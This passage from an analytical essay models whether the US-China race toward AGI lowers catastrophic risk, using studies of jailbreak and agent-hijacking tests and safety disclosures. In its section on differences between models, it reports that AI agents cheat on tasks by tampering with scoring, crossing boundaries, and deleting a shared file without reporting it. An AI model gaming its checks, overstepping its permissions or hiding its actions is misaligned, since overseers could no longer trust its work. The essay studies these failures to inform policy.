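In both cases, fear moves the state towards the speed with the lowest total risk. Whether it speeds up depends on what was limiting its speed before. In Tan's model, the limit is the cost of deployment, so a large enough saviour premium can make a reluctant state deploy. But if the prize is so valuable that cost hardly matters, a state that wants to win will already be going faster than is safest. Greater fear can then make it race more slowly, even as it becomes more determined not to yield.

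The more valuable the prize for winning the race, the less fear can speed a state up. This seriously limits the claim that fearful states race harder, because many advocates of racing think the prize is enormous.

A state that is sure to win should slow down, because more speed can only add to its own risk. A state with a large lead should also slow down. Suppose its chance of winning against the same rival is 95 percent and its own risk is 10 percent, which makes the total risk 11 percent. If slowing down cuts its own risk to 8 percent and its chance of winning to 90 percent, the total risk falls to 10.2 percent.

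Aschenbrenner made a similar point in 2024 to argue for racing. He wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could later give up part of it to do more work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work, because China might attack before the American project was finished and because the plan relies on a government that treats safety as an important goal. They note that the Trump administration has declared that it aims for global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

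The plan also leaves out the safety work given up to get the lead. If the United States cuts safety work to move ahead, and China does the same to keep up, the time the winner can later spend on safety has to make up for all the time both have lost.

### Why extreme pessimism stops favouring racing

A state that thinks AGI is extremely dangerous may have less reason to race than one that thinks it is moderately dangerous. Racing lowers the total risk only if the state's extra care makes a difference, and care makes little difference if nearly every attempt will fail.

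Suppose a state uses two independent safeguards against losing control of its AGI and its rival uses only one. Each safeguard fails with probability h. The state loses control only if both fail, so its risk is h², while its rival's is h. The gap is h(1 − h). The last column of the table uses Tan's formula for the advantage of leading, with a prize of 20, a cost of 10 and D = 100.

| Chance that each safeguard fails (h) | Own risk | Rival's risk | Gap | Advantage of leading |
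|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 9 points | 18.8 |
| 30% | 9% | 30% | 21 points | 29.2 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25 points | 30.0 |
| 80% | 64% | 80% | 16 points | 13.2 |
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 5 points | −3.3 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | −10.0 |

The gap is largest when each safeguard is as likely to work as to fail, and it disappears when failure is certain. The advantage of leading peaks at a slightly lower risk of failure, when h is about 42 percent, because greater danger also makes the state less likely to collect the prize. When h is 95 percent, the state would rather let its rival go first than pay to deploy a system that will probably fail too.

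The danger from hurrying narrows the range further. With an even chance of winning, racing lowers the total risk by half the gap, before counting that danger. If hurrying adds five percentage points of risk, racing lowers the total risk only when h is between about 11 and 89 percent. Optimists and extreme pessimists would therefore both conclude that racing raises the total risk.

The same pattern appears without counting safeguards. AGI might be so easy to control that both states would succeed, or so hard that both would fail, and the state's extra care matters only between these extremes. As people become more pessimistic, they may first see this middle case as more likely, which strengthens the argument for racing, and later come to think that neither state could be careful enough, which weakens it.

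The example assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If both depend on the same training or testing method, one mistake could defeat both, and the gap would be smaller at every level of danger. A state that treats safeguards with a shared weakness as independent will overestimate the benefit of winning.

Whether a victory stops the loser also matters more when the danger is extreme. Roussel and colleagues assume it does, but acknowledge that a losing state might carry on and build its own system. Suppose a state with a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe beats a rival with a 30 percent risk. If the rival is certain to deploy afterwards, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 37 percent, compared with 30 percent if the state had never raced. Winning lowers the total risk only if the rival is less than about 74 percent likely to deploy later.

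Gan's companies are in a similar position, because all of them add to the danger while they develop AI, no matter which one wins. In the main scenario, a careful company that speeds up adds its own risk without removing anyone else's.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if a loser's uncontrolled AI can also cause a catastrophe, a high enough probability of failure makes stopping the better choice whatever the rival does. Let m be the chance that a loser's uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe. Under the essay's payoffs, if the two states are equally matched and their systems fail independently, a state should stop once the risk from each system passes 1/(mD). With D at 9, this threshold is 22 percent if m is one half and 56 percent if m is one fifth. If m is one tenth, a state whose rival is racing would keep racing at any risk below certainty.

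A state that thinks both sides would almost certainly fail gains little safety by yielding alone, since the rival's AGI would probably cause the same catastrophe. It needs both sides to stop. Fudenberg and Koh find something similar when they compare unrestrained racing with lasting joint restraint for two equally careful firms. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only restraint is when it is high. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that cannot resume once they have stopped. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot properly observe whether a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first.

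## What states can know about a rival's safety practices

The probabilities in the general condition for racing are a government's guesses about a project it mostly can't see. To treat a rival's carelessness as a reason to race, a government has to believe that the rival is careless now, that it would stay careless if no one were racing it, that it is capable enough to finish, and that the government's own laboratories would be more careful even under pressure. Most public evidence concerns only the first of these beliefs.

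### Four beliefs and what would test them

| Belief | Would support it | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is careless now | Its developers skip control tests, or deploy systems that fail them | They delay or cancel systems because of test results |
| It would stay careless unopposed | It cut corners even when it had a comfortable lead | It became stricter when its competitors slowed down |
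| It can finish | It reaches new abilities first, by its own methods | It keeps matching other developers' results months later |
| One's own practice is better under pressure | One's own laboratories kept to their safety limits when this cost them the lead | They loosened those limits, or lost control of systems, as competitors got closer |

The hardest thing for a state to check is whether its rival would stay careless without competition. American and Chinese developers are already competing, so each government sees only how the other side behaves under that pressure. This is evidence of how risky the rival is when it is hurrying, but the case for racing also depends on how risky it would be if unopposed.

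In the example used for the general condition, the hurried rival's risk is 40 percent, and a government with an even chance of winning faces a total risk of 25 percent if it races. Whether racing reduces the risk depends on how the rival would behave unopposed, which the government has not observed. If the rival would be just as careless, racing cuts the total risk by 15 percentage points. If it would slow down and bring its risk down to 20 percent, racing adds 5 points.

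Evidence that a rival is less safe under competitive pressure can weaken the case for racing. If the rival's risk of causing a catastrophe is 30 percent when unopposed, racing no longer lowers the total risk once the rival's risk when hurried exceeds 50 percent. A government that learns of sloppy work in a rival's laboratories therefore needs to ask whether competition is causing it.

Whether racing lowers the total risk also depends on how likely the rival is to be able to build AGI. Suppose a state that yields doesn't build AGI itself. If the rival can't build it either, yielding carries no risk, while a state that raced would win and run its own 10 percent risk unnecessarily. With the other numbers as in the general example, racing lowers the total risk only if the rival is more than 67 percent likely to be able to build AGI. The state's own risk must also stay below 20 percent while it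 hurries.

### Tests of Chinese models

Most of the American government's published tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its testers sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

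CAISI also tested AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks for a user. Attackers can try to hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the American models.

These differences are large, but the jailbreak test measures protection against misuse, not loss of control. A model that helps a criminal is doing what its user asked, whereas an AI system that people have lost control of acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, including its developer. A laboratory could train a model to refuse every dangerous request without knowing how to control a far more capable one, and a model that helps anyone with anything might still be easy to switch off. Hijacking is a little closer to loss of control because a hijacked agent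 no longer works for its user, but the threat still comes from an outsider.

Misuse matters to the race if it could harm both countries, as an engineered pandemic would. The more recent evidence on how well Chinese models resist misuse is mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, both with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than the American ones.

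None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI developed for the test for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. An official who had read only the DeepSeek results from ten months earlier would have expected GLM-5.2 to do much worse.

Part of the remaining difference comes from how companies release their models. Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run a copy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but in the safeguard tests it ran the American models with the extra filters that their companies provide to the public. CAISI notes that tests of Z.ai's own service might have given different results.

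This is a fair measure of what an attacker can get, because filters on a company's servers don't protect a downloaded copy, and people can remove the refusals trained into it. But it doesn't measure well how carefully Z.ai would handle a powerful system that it kept to itself.

Tests of newer Chinese models have also found weak protection against misuse. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot AI's model did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's model between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the study.

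The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A developer that can't get today's model to follow instructions has little reason to expect a stronger one to follow them. But a government would have to see how its own laboratories' models did on the same test before it could conclude that those laboratories were safer.

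The American government has a stake in these comparisons as well. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said American AI dominated. The same evaluation counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which matters to a government but has no bearing on whether anyone can control AGI. The government's stake affects which questions the testers ask, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI did publish the good results for GLM-5.2.

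### What Chinese developers and officials disclose

Outsiders can test a published model, but they depend mainly on the company's disclosures to learn what it decides to do about the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had published safety results that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had them by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

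Chinese developers that don't publish safety test results may still have tested their models privately. How much a government can learn from their silence depends on how often a careful company would have published. Suppose a government thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful developers publish results for 10 percent of releases and careless ones for 2 percent. If the developer publishes nothing about one release, the government's estimate of the chance that it is careless should rise only from 50 to 52 percent. A published result should lower that estimate to 17 percent.

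The SemiAnalysis count also gives a minor model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026. Without a matching count of American releases, it can't show which country discloses more.

Written policies give a better idea of what a company considers dangerous. DeepSeek published one on December 3, 2026. As Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes it, the policy names loss of control as one of four key risks, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation. It sorts unreleased models into three tiers:

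- A model in the lowest tier is less capable, in the relevant field, than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can release it once it has passed a safety assessment.
- A model in the middle tier is at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model, but has not reached the level of the most advanced models that companies keep closed. It needs further risk analysis and the approval of a new ethics committee.
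- A model in the top tier has reached that level. It also needs the committee's approval, and DeepSeek can release its weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety.

DeepSeek says it will not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, which is evidence against the belief that a leading Chinese developer ignores loss of control. But the policy's risk tiers depend on what competitors have already released, so a model could move into a lower tier when another company publishes a stronger one. That makes sense for misuse, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can already download a better one. It makes less sense for loss of control, because another company's release does not make DeepSeek's model easier to control. The approval rules that Yicai Global describes also concern release, but a dangerous system could escape from a laboratory that never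 meant to release it.

A company shows its concern for safety more convincingly by accepting a disadvantage than by publishing a policy. Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks for safety testing. At the time, some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones were "forging ahead", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

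The two-week delay was a small sacrifice, and Fasano and colleagues still found the safeguards easy to bypass. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Still, seeing such a delay should make a government less sure that its rival would be careless if it had more time.

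Some Chinese researchers test for dangers much closer to loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses whether models strategically deceive people, copy themselves or carry out AI research outside anyone's control. A foreign official who looked only at refusal rates would miss this work. However, it doesn't show that commercial developers act on the findings.

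There is also evidence that models can get better at refusing harmful requests without becoming easier to control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced results from the organisation's own tests of frontier models. According to the headline, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. If so, a government that inferred better control from better refusals would be too optimistic about its rival's safety or its own.

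Chinese officials' beliefs about loss of control are harder to establish. The newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged it as a risk. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #24*, described a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank could still believe that losing control would be terrible, and its ranking could change quickly if AGI seemed closer.

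Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes proposed Chinese standards for AI agents. The standards deal mainly with everyday problems such as data leaks, but they also limit autonomy and include ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about control.

China's leaders have spoken about AI risk in more general terms. A top official warned against unchecked global competition in AI, according to the headline of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Later that year, the organisers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan on global AI governance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference said the plan contained detailed safety proposals but noted that it was unclear how they would be carried out. Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in 2026. His attendance shows how much AI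 matters to the leadership, but ambition would explain it just as well as fear would.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against inferring too much agreement from shared talk of safety. It argues that the Communist Party sees AI as a source of national strength and keeps its own political goals central, which limits what Chinese companies and scientists can do. A Chinese developer may therefore understand the danger and still lack the freedom to slow down. A foreign government would need evidence of both the developers' views and the state's, but the developers' views are easier to find.

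### How much models differ within one country

A government that compares "American safety" with "Chinese safety" is averaging over companies that behave very differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

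All the models in the table below come from American companies. The figures for the Claude models, the Grok models and Gemini 3.8 Flash are in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Company | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
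| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from American companies, cheated the most of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested. Open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI and the American company Nvidia were also among the worst. The best results all came from American companies. One Google DeepMind model cheated almost eight times as often as another, so these rates can't simply reflect how much a company cares about safety.

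Gray Swan classes cheating as a loss-of-control risk because a model that cheats is pursuing something other than what its user wanted. The argument for taking such behaviour seriously is that it points to larger problems where the stakes are higher, as in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

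A cheating rate of 0.8 percent doesn't mean a 0.8 percent chance of catastrophe. The test covers ordinary tasks that people can check, and is weak evidence about a system that is better than its testers at hiding what it does. The same companies can also look worse on a different test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker. American laboratories have also had serious containment failures.

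For a government deciding whether to race, these differences mean that its own risk depends on which of its companies would win. Suppose a country has a careful laboratory with a 5 percent risk and a careless one with a 40 percent risk. If the country wins, the careful laboratory has a 60 percent chance of being the winner, so the country's own risk is 19 percent. If hurrying favours the careless laboratory and lowers the careful one's chance to 40 percent, the country's own risk rises to 26 percent, although neither laboratory has become less safe.

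In the general example, racing lowers the total risk only if the state's own risk stays below 20 percent. A government that correctly believes it has the most careful laboratory in the world could therefore still be wrong to race. It could also misjudge its rival by relying on the average of nine Chinese companies, because the habits of the one or two that might finish first matter more.

### Whether the rival could finish

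The evidence about capability is better, because testers can give Chinese and American models the same problems. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

The size of the lag depends on the skill. GLM-5.2 scored almost as well as the best American models on mathematics contests. It scored 42 percent on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting whole programs in another programming language, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. Performance on difficult software work is probably better evidence of a country's ability to build AGI than performance on contest problems, and developers are less likely to have trained their models on a private test.

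In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the model reached an average of step 17 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. But the gap may be closing. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by four to seven months, while the open models it had tested from the first nine months of 2025 trailed by six to ten months.

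A six-month lag between released models does not show whether the rival could reach AGI alone. Following a path that others have shown to be possible may be much easier than going first, so a developer that is good at catching up might struggle with no one to follow. But a government can't see what either side's companies, or the rival's military, have kept secret.

Because of the lag, it matters how long a state would yield for. If both sides otherwise kept to their recent pace, American developers could stop for three months and still lead a rival like Z.ai by about three months. It is much more plausible that the rival would finish first if the halt lasted several years. An official who opposes a short delay for testing by saying that China would win is claiming more than these measurements support.

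As the gap shrinks, the rival becomes more likely to finish if the state yields, which strengthens the case for racing. But the rival also becomes more likely to win if the state races, and in the general example racing lowers the total risk only while the state's chance of winning is above one in three.

### Comparing one's own care with a rival's

Even if a government could test every public model perfectly, it would know more about safety practices at its own laboratories than at its rival's. It can ask its own developers which releases they postponed, which faults they fixed and which staff review their work. From the rival it sees only finished models, official statements and whatever its spies find. It therefore takes precautions that leave no public trace into account when judging its own laboratories, but not when judging its rival's.

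Suppose two developers each run a 20 percent risk, but outsiders can see only some of a developer's precautions and so estimate its risk at 30 percent. A state that knows its own developer well will think its developer is ten percentage points safer than the rival's. With D at 50, this mistaken belief creates a saviour premium of 5 and lowers Tan's preemption threshold from 12.5 to 6.25.

Secrecy also hides failures, so a state can overestimate how safe its rival's practices are. A country whose laboratories report their accidents may look more careless than one whose laboratories conceal them. A government may also overestimate the safety of its own companies if they tell officials about their safety teams but not their near misses.

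People also tend to favour themselves when they compare themselves with others. Svenson (1981), in *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the others in their group. He found that 88 percent of the Americans and 77 percent of the Swedes thought they were safer than the median driver, though at most half of each group could have been right.

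The bias can also lead people to underrate themselves. *Lake Wobegon Be Gone!* (Kruger, 1999) found that people rate themselves above average at easy things and below average at hard ones such as juggling. Kruger attributes this to people thinking mainly about their own ability and giving too little weight to everyone else's. If officials reason the same way, how they rate their own safety practices against a rival's will depend largely on which tasks they have in mind. A government that thinks of test procedures and review boards, which it knows how to run, will tend to overrate itself. One that thinks of controlling a superhuman system, which nobody knows how to do, might underrate itself and be too willing to let a rival lead.

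These were studies of individuals, most of them students, who lost nothing by being wrong. A government has analysts whose job is to study the rival, and it can set up bodies that report unwelcome results, as CAISI did when it found GLM-5.2 hard to hijack. But it also hears from people with a reason to exaggerate. A company that wants public money or lighter regulation gains if officials think its foreign competitors are reckless. Leaders can also choose advisers who agree with them. We can't infer from research on drivers whether these pressures make the bias larger or smaller in a government.

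People who tend to overrate themselves can still be right about a particular comparison. Published tests give an American official good evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are harder to misuse than DeepSeek's or Z.ai's, and that they cheat less than Z.ai's. The official would need much more evidence to conclude that whichever American laboratory won a hurried race would control AGI better than a Chinese laboratory that had time to be careful.

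Officials could reduce the bias by deciding what counts as careless before they know whose model they are judging. An official who takes GLM-5.3's tendency to ignore instructions as a sign that China can't be trusted with AGI should then be ready to explain why an American model that cheated in 62.8 percent of its runs is not a similar sign about the United States.

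## What happens when each state thinks the other is careless

When two rival states each believe they develop AI more safely than the other, at most one of them is right. If both race because of this belief, the race can become the main source of the danger they are trying to prevent.

### Two states with the same mistake

Suppose two states are equally capable and equally careful, and each has an even chance of winning. Either would run a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it won without hurrying and a 25 percent risk if it won while hurrying. For the reasons that lead governments to misjudge their rivals, each believes its own risk is only 10 percent and its rival's is 30 percent if unopposed and 40 percent if hurried.

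| | What each state believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Own risk if it races and wins | 10% | 25% |
| Hurried rival's risk | 40% | 25% |
| Unopposed rival's risk | 30% | 15% |
| Total risk if the state yields | 30% | 15% |
| Total risk if both race | 25% | 25% |

Each state races because it believes this will cut the total risk from 30 to 25 percent, but the race actually raises the risk from 15 to 25 percent. Both states correctly estimate the danger of racing but overestimate the risk without a race, and neither will ever see what would have happened without one.

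The mistake does more harm as fear grows. With a prize of 1 and D at 10, each state thinks racing is better than yielding by 0.95, when it is worse by about 0.6. With D at 50, each thinks racing is better by 2.95, when it is worse by about 4.6. If they knew the true risks, either would yield once D passed 3.75.

Correcting either belief alone would reverse the effect of fear. A state that learned its own risk when hurrying was 25 percent, but still thought its rival careless, would expect racing to raise the total risk from 30 to 32.5 percent. A state that learned the truth about its rival, but still put its own risk at 10 percent, would expect racing to raise the total from 15 to 17.5 percent. A government can therefore keep fear from pushing it to race, without any foreign intelligence, if it finds out how its own laboratories behave when they hurry.

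One of the two states might be right. If one really has a 10 percent risk and the other is careless, the best result is for the careless one to yield, which would lower the total risk to 10 percent or less. But the careless state thinks it is the careful one, so it races too, and the total risk stays at 25 percent.

### Is this a unilateralist's curse?

Tan says the formula for the saviour premium formalises the "unilateralist's curse". The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) and describes what can go wrong when any one member of a group can take a step that affects them all. In one of the paper's examples, each of 20 countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but it happens because one decides in favour.

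In one model, each of N actors estimates the value of a step to everyone. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each actor has a probability p of wrongly estimating that it is positive, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is 16 percent. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step is then 29 percent with two actors, about 50 percent with four and 58 percent with five. This can happen even if every actor is unselfish and unbiased, because the actor who overestimates the value most decides the outcome for everyone.

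Tan's saviour premium exists only because a state thinks the value of the step depends on who takes it, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that it doesn't. The curse also requires somebody to make a mistake, but under the premium a state has the same incentive to go first even if it is correct about its rival's carelessness.

Fear of catastrophe also has a different effect in the curse than in Tan's formula. In the curse, the actor who goes ahead is the one who sees the least danger. If the catastrophe became worse, so that the true value of the step fell from −1 to −2 while the errors stayed the same size, the chance that at least one of two actors would take it would fall from 29 to 4.5 percent. If the errors doubled too, the chance would stay at 29 percent. In Tan's formula, a worse catastrophe makes a state that trusts itself more eager to act, so Tan is wrong to treat the formula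 as a version of the curse.

The curse does apply to the decision to start a race if one state's hurrying makes the other hurry too. Suppose each of two careful states has a 20 percent chance of overestimating its rival's carelessness enough to start racing. The chance of a race is then 36 percent, and any race is started by a state that made this mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case with elements of both the curse and Tan's model. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, fear of a German bomb led Rotblat to confide in colleagues, which set off the British project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed. One person's estimate was enough to start the work, as in the curse, and that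 estimate was about a rival, as in Tan's model.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor should ask how far it would trust its own estimate if everyone else had reached the opposite conclusion. In one version of their model, where an action is as likely to be good as bad, an actor on its own should go ahead if its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. By the same reasoning, a government that finds the safety case for racing only slightly stronger than the case against it should hold back.

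According to a theorem by Robert Aumann, two perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. A government that is sure it is the careful one should therefore become less sure when it learns that its rival is equally confident. But as Bostrom and colleagues note, people rarely start from the same beliefs, and a government can easily dismiss its rival's confidence as propaganda.

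Actors who can't agree could still accept a common decision. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that international negotiation often has this effect already, which is why it seems unlikely that one city would start cooling the planet over everyone else's objections. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. The United States and China have no shared institution that could decide which of them may build AGI.

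### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes several ways to change what states gain and lose in the race, including a treaty that makes the winner share the prize. If two equally safe states split it evenly, only the leader pays for the deployment, so neither wants to go first. Tan expects the fear of error to replace the fear of missing out.

However, a state that thinks its rival careless is mainly afraid of its rival's errors. Tan works out prize-sharing only for states that are equally safe. The calculation here extends it to a state that thinks itself safer. If the follower gets a share S, the advantage of leading is:

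[(1 − S)π_self − Sπ_rival]V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

With equal shares, this becomes:

(π_self − π_rival)V/2 − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The saviour premium, D(π_self − π_rival), is unchanged. The state also keeps a small interest in the prize, because half a prize is worth more when the safer developer is trying to win it. The table uses a deployment cost of 10 and the earlier estimates of 0.8 for the state's chance of safety and 0.6 for its rival's.

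| Severity (D) | No sharing: leading beats following if V is above | Equal shares: leading beats following if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 60 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing the prize strongly restrains a state that isn't very afraid, but it doesn't stop a state with D at 50, which would deploy even if there were no prize. The treaty could still help indirectly by restraining a rival that races only for gain, since the fearful state would then have less reason to expect a reckless deployment.

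### Making the winner pay for failure

Tan's other main proposal is liability. Before deploying AGI, a state would have to place a large sum in an account it doesn't control. In Tan's formula, the state loses the money if its AGI fails, so the expected cost is the deposit multiplied by 1 − π. For equally safe states, Tan finds that a deposit of 2D would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states together. In the example where D is 50, that happens when the prize reaches 37.5.

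A state that thinks its rival careless needs a larger deterrent. By a calculation made here, the deposit offsets the saviour premium only if it is larger than:

D(π_self − π_rival)/(1 − π_self)

With the same estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, this equals D. A deposit of 2D would therefore raise the threshold only to 25, and reaching 37.5 would take a deposit of 3D.

The formula also shows that this kind of liability has the least effect on the states that most trust their own AGI, because they don't expect to lose their deposits. If a state put its own chance of safety at 95 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, the gap would still be 20 points, but the deposit would have to exceed 4D to offset the premium.

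Tan's description of the scheme avoids this problem, although the formula doesn't reflect it. A state would forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the AGI later failed. The loss would then be certain, however careful the state thought it was, and would only have to exceed the premium itself, which is 10 in both examples.

The deposit would still have to grow with D, and Tan accepts that no state could post twice the cost of global ruin. Tan expects liability to work best for disasters that people would survive. Liability also requires someone to hold the money and enforce the rules, which is much harder to arrange for governments than for companies. If both states were bound, though, liability would address the fear directly. A rival that expected to fail its safety tests would be less likely to deploy, so the fearful state would have less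 to prevent.

### Sharing safety methods

Giving a rival better safety methods narrows the gap that creates the saviour premium. This can help even if the gap is imaginary, because a state that has taught its rival everything it knows has less reason to think the rival ignorant. But sharing methods won't reassure a state that thinks its rival already knows them and chooses not to use them.

Safer technology can also tempt states to take more risks with it, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study this in their model of a leader and a laggard, which can wait, deploy a cautious version of a technology or deploy their most capable one. In an example with low enmity, what they do depends on how likely the most capable version is to cause a disaster each time a state uses it:

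- If the risk is above about 20 percent, both can be content to wait, and they use only cautious versions if the laggard catches up.
- If it is between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader uses its cautious version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use their most capable versions.
- If it is below about 17 percent, both use their most capable versions from the start.

Using the settings behind this example, the overall risk that the race ends in disaster works out as follows:

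| Risk each time a state uses its most capable version | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 22% | 4% |
| 18% | 9% |
| 16% | 17% |

A technical improvement that cut the risk of one deployment from 22 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster about four times as likely. Once both states use their most capable versions regardless, further improvements reduce the overall risk, but it would still be slightly above 5 percent even if the risk of one deployment fell to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows.

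These figures describe the safest of the stable outcomes in the model, and states might not reach it. The result also depends on enmity. Bitter rivals are already willing to use riskier technology, so making it safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider waiting until a safety advance is large enough to cut the danger substantially, or working on a less powerful version that states could use instead.

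Sharing is probably worthwhile for the two suspicious states, since they are already racing. Restraint is more fragile when it rests on a state's fear of its own technology. A government that has held back because it doesn't know how to control AGI might go ahead after receiving a method that only partly works.

### Letting each side inspect the other

The two states in the example could also let inspectors into each other's laboratories. If an inspector could show that the rival's risk of catastrophe was 15 percent when unopposed and 25 percent when hurried, there would be no safety reason to race.

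But inspectors who arrive during a race see only how people work when they are hurrying. Suppose a government learns that its rival's risk is 25 percent and assumes the risk would be just as high without competition. If the government still puts its own risk at 10 percent, it will now think that racing cuts the total risk from 25 to 17.5 percent. The reduction it expects has grown from 5 points before the inspection to 7.5, so accurate information about the rival has strengthened the mistaken case for racing.

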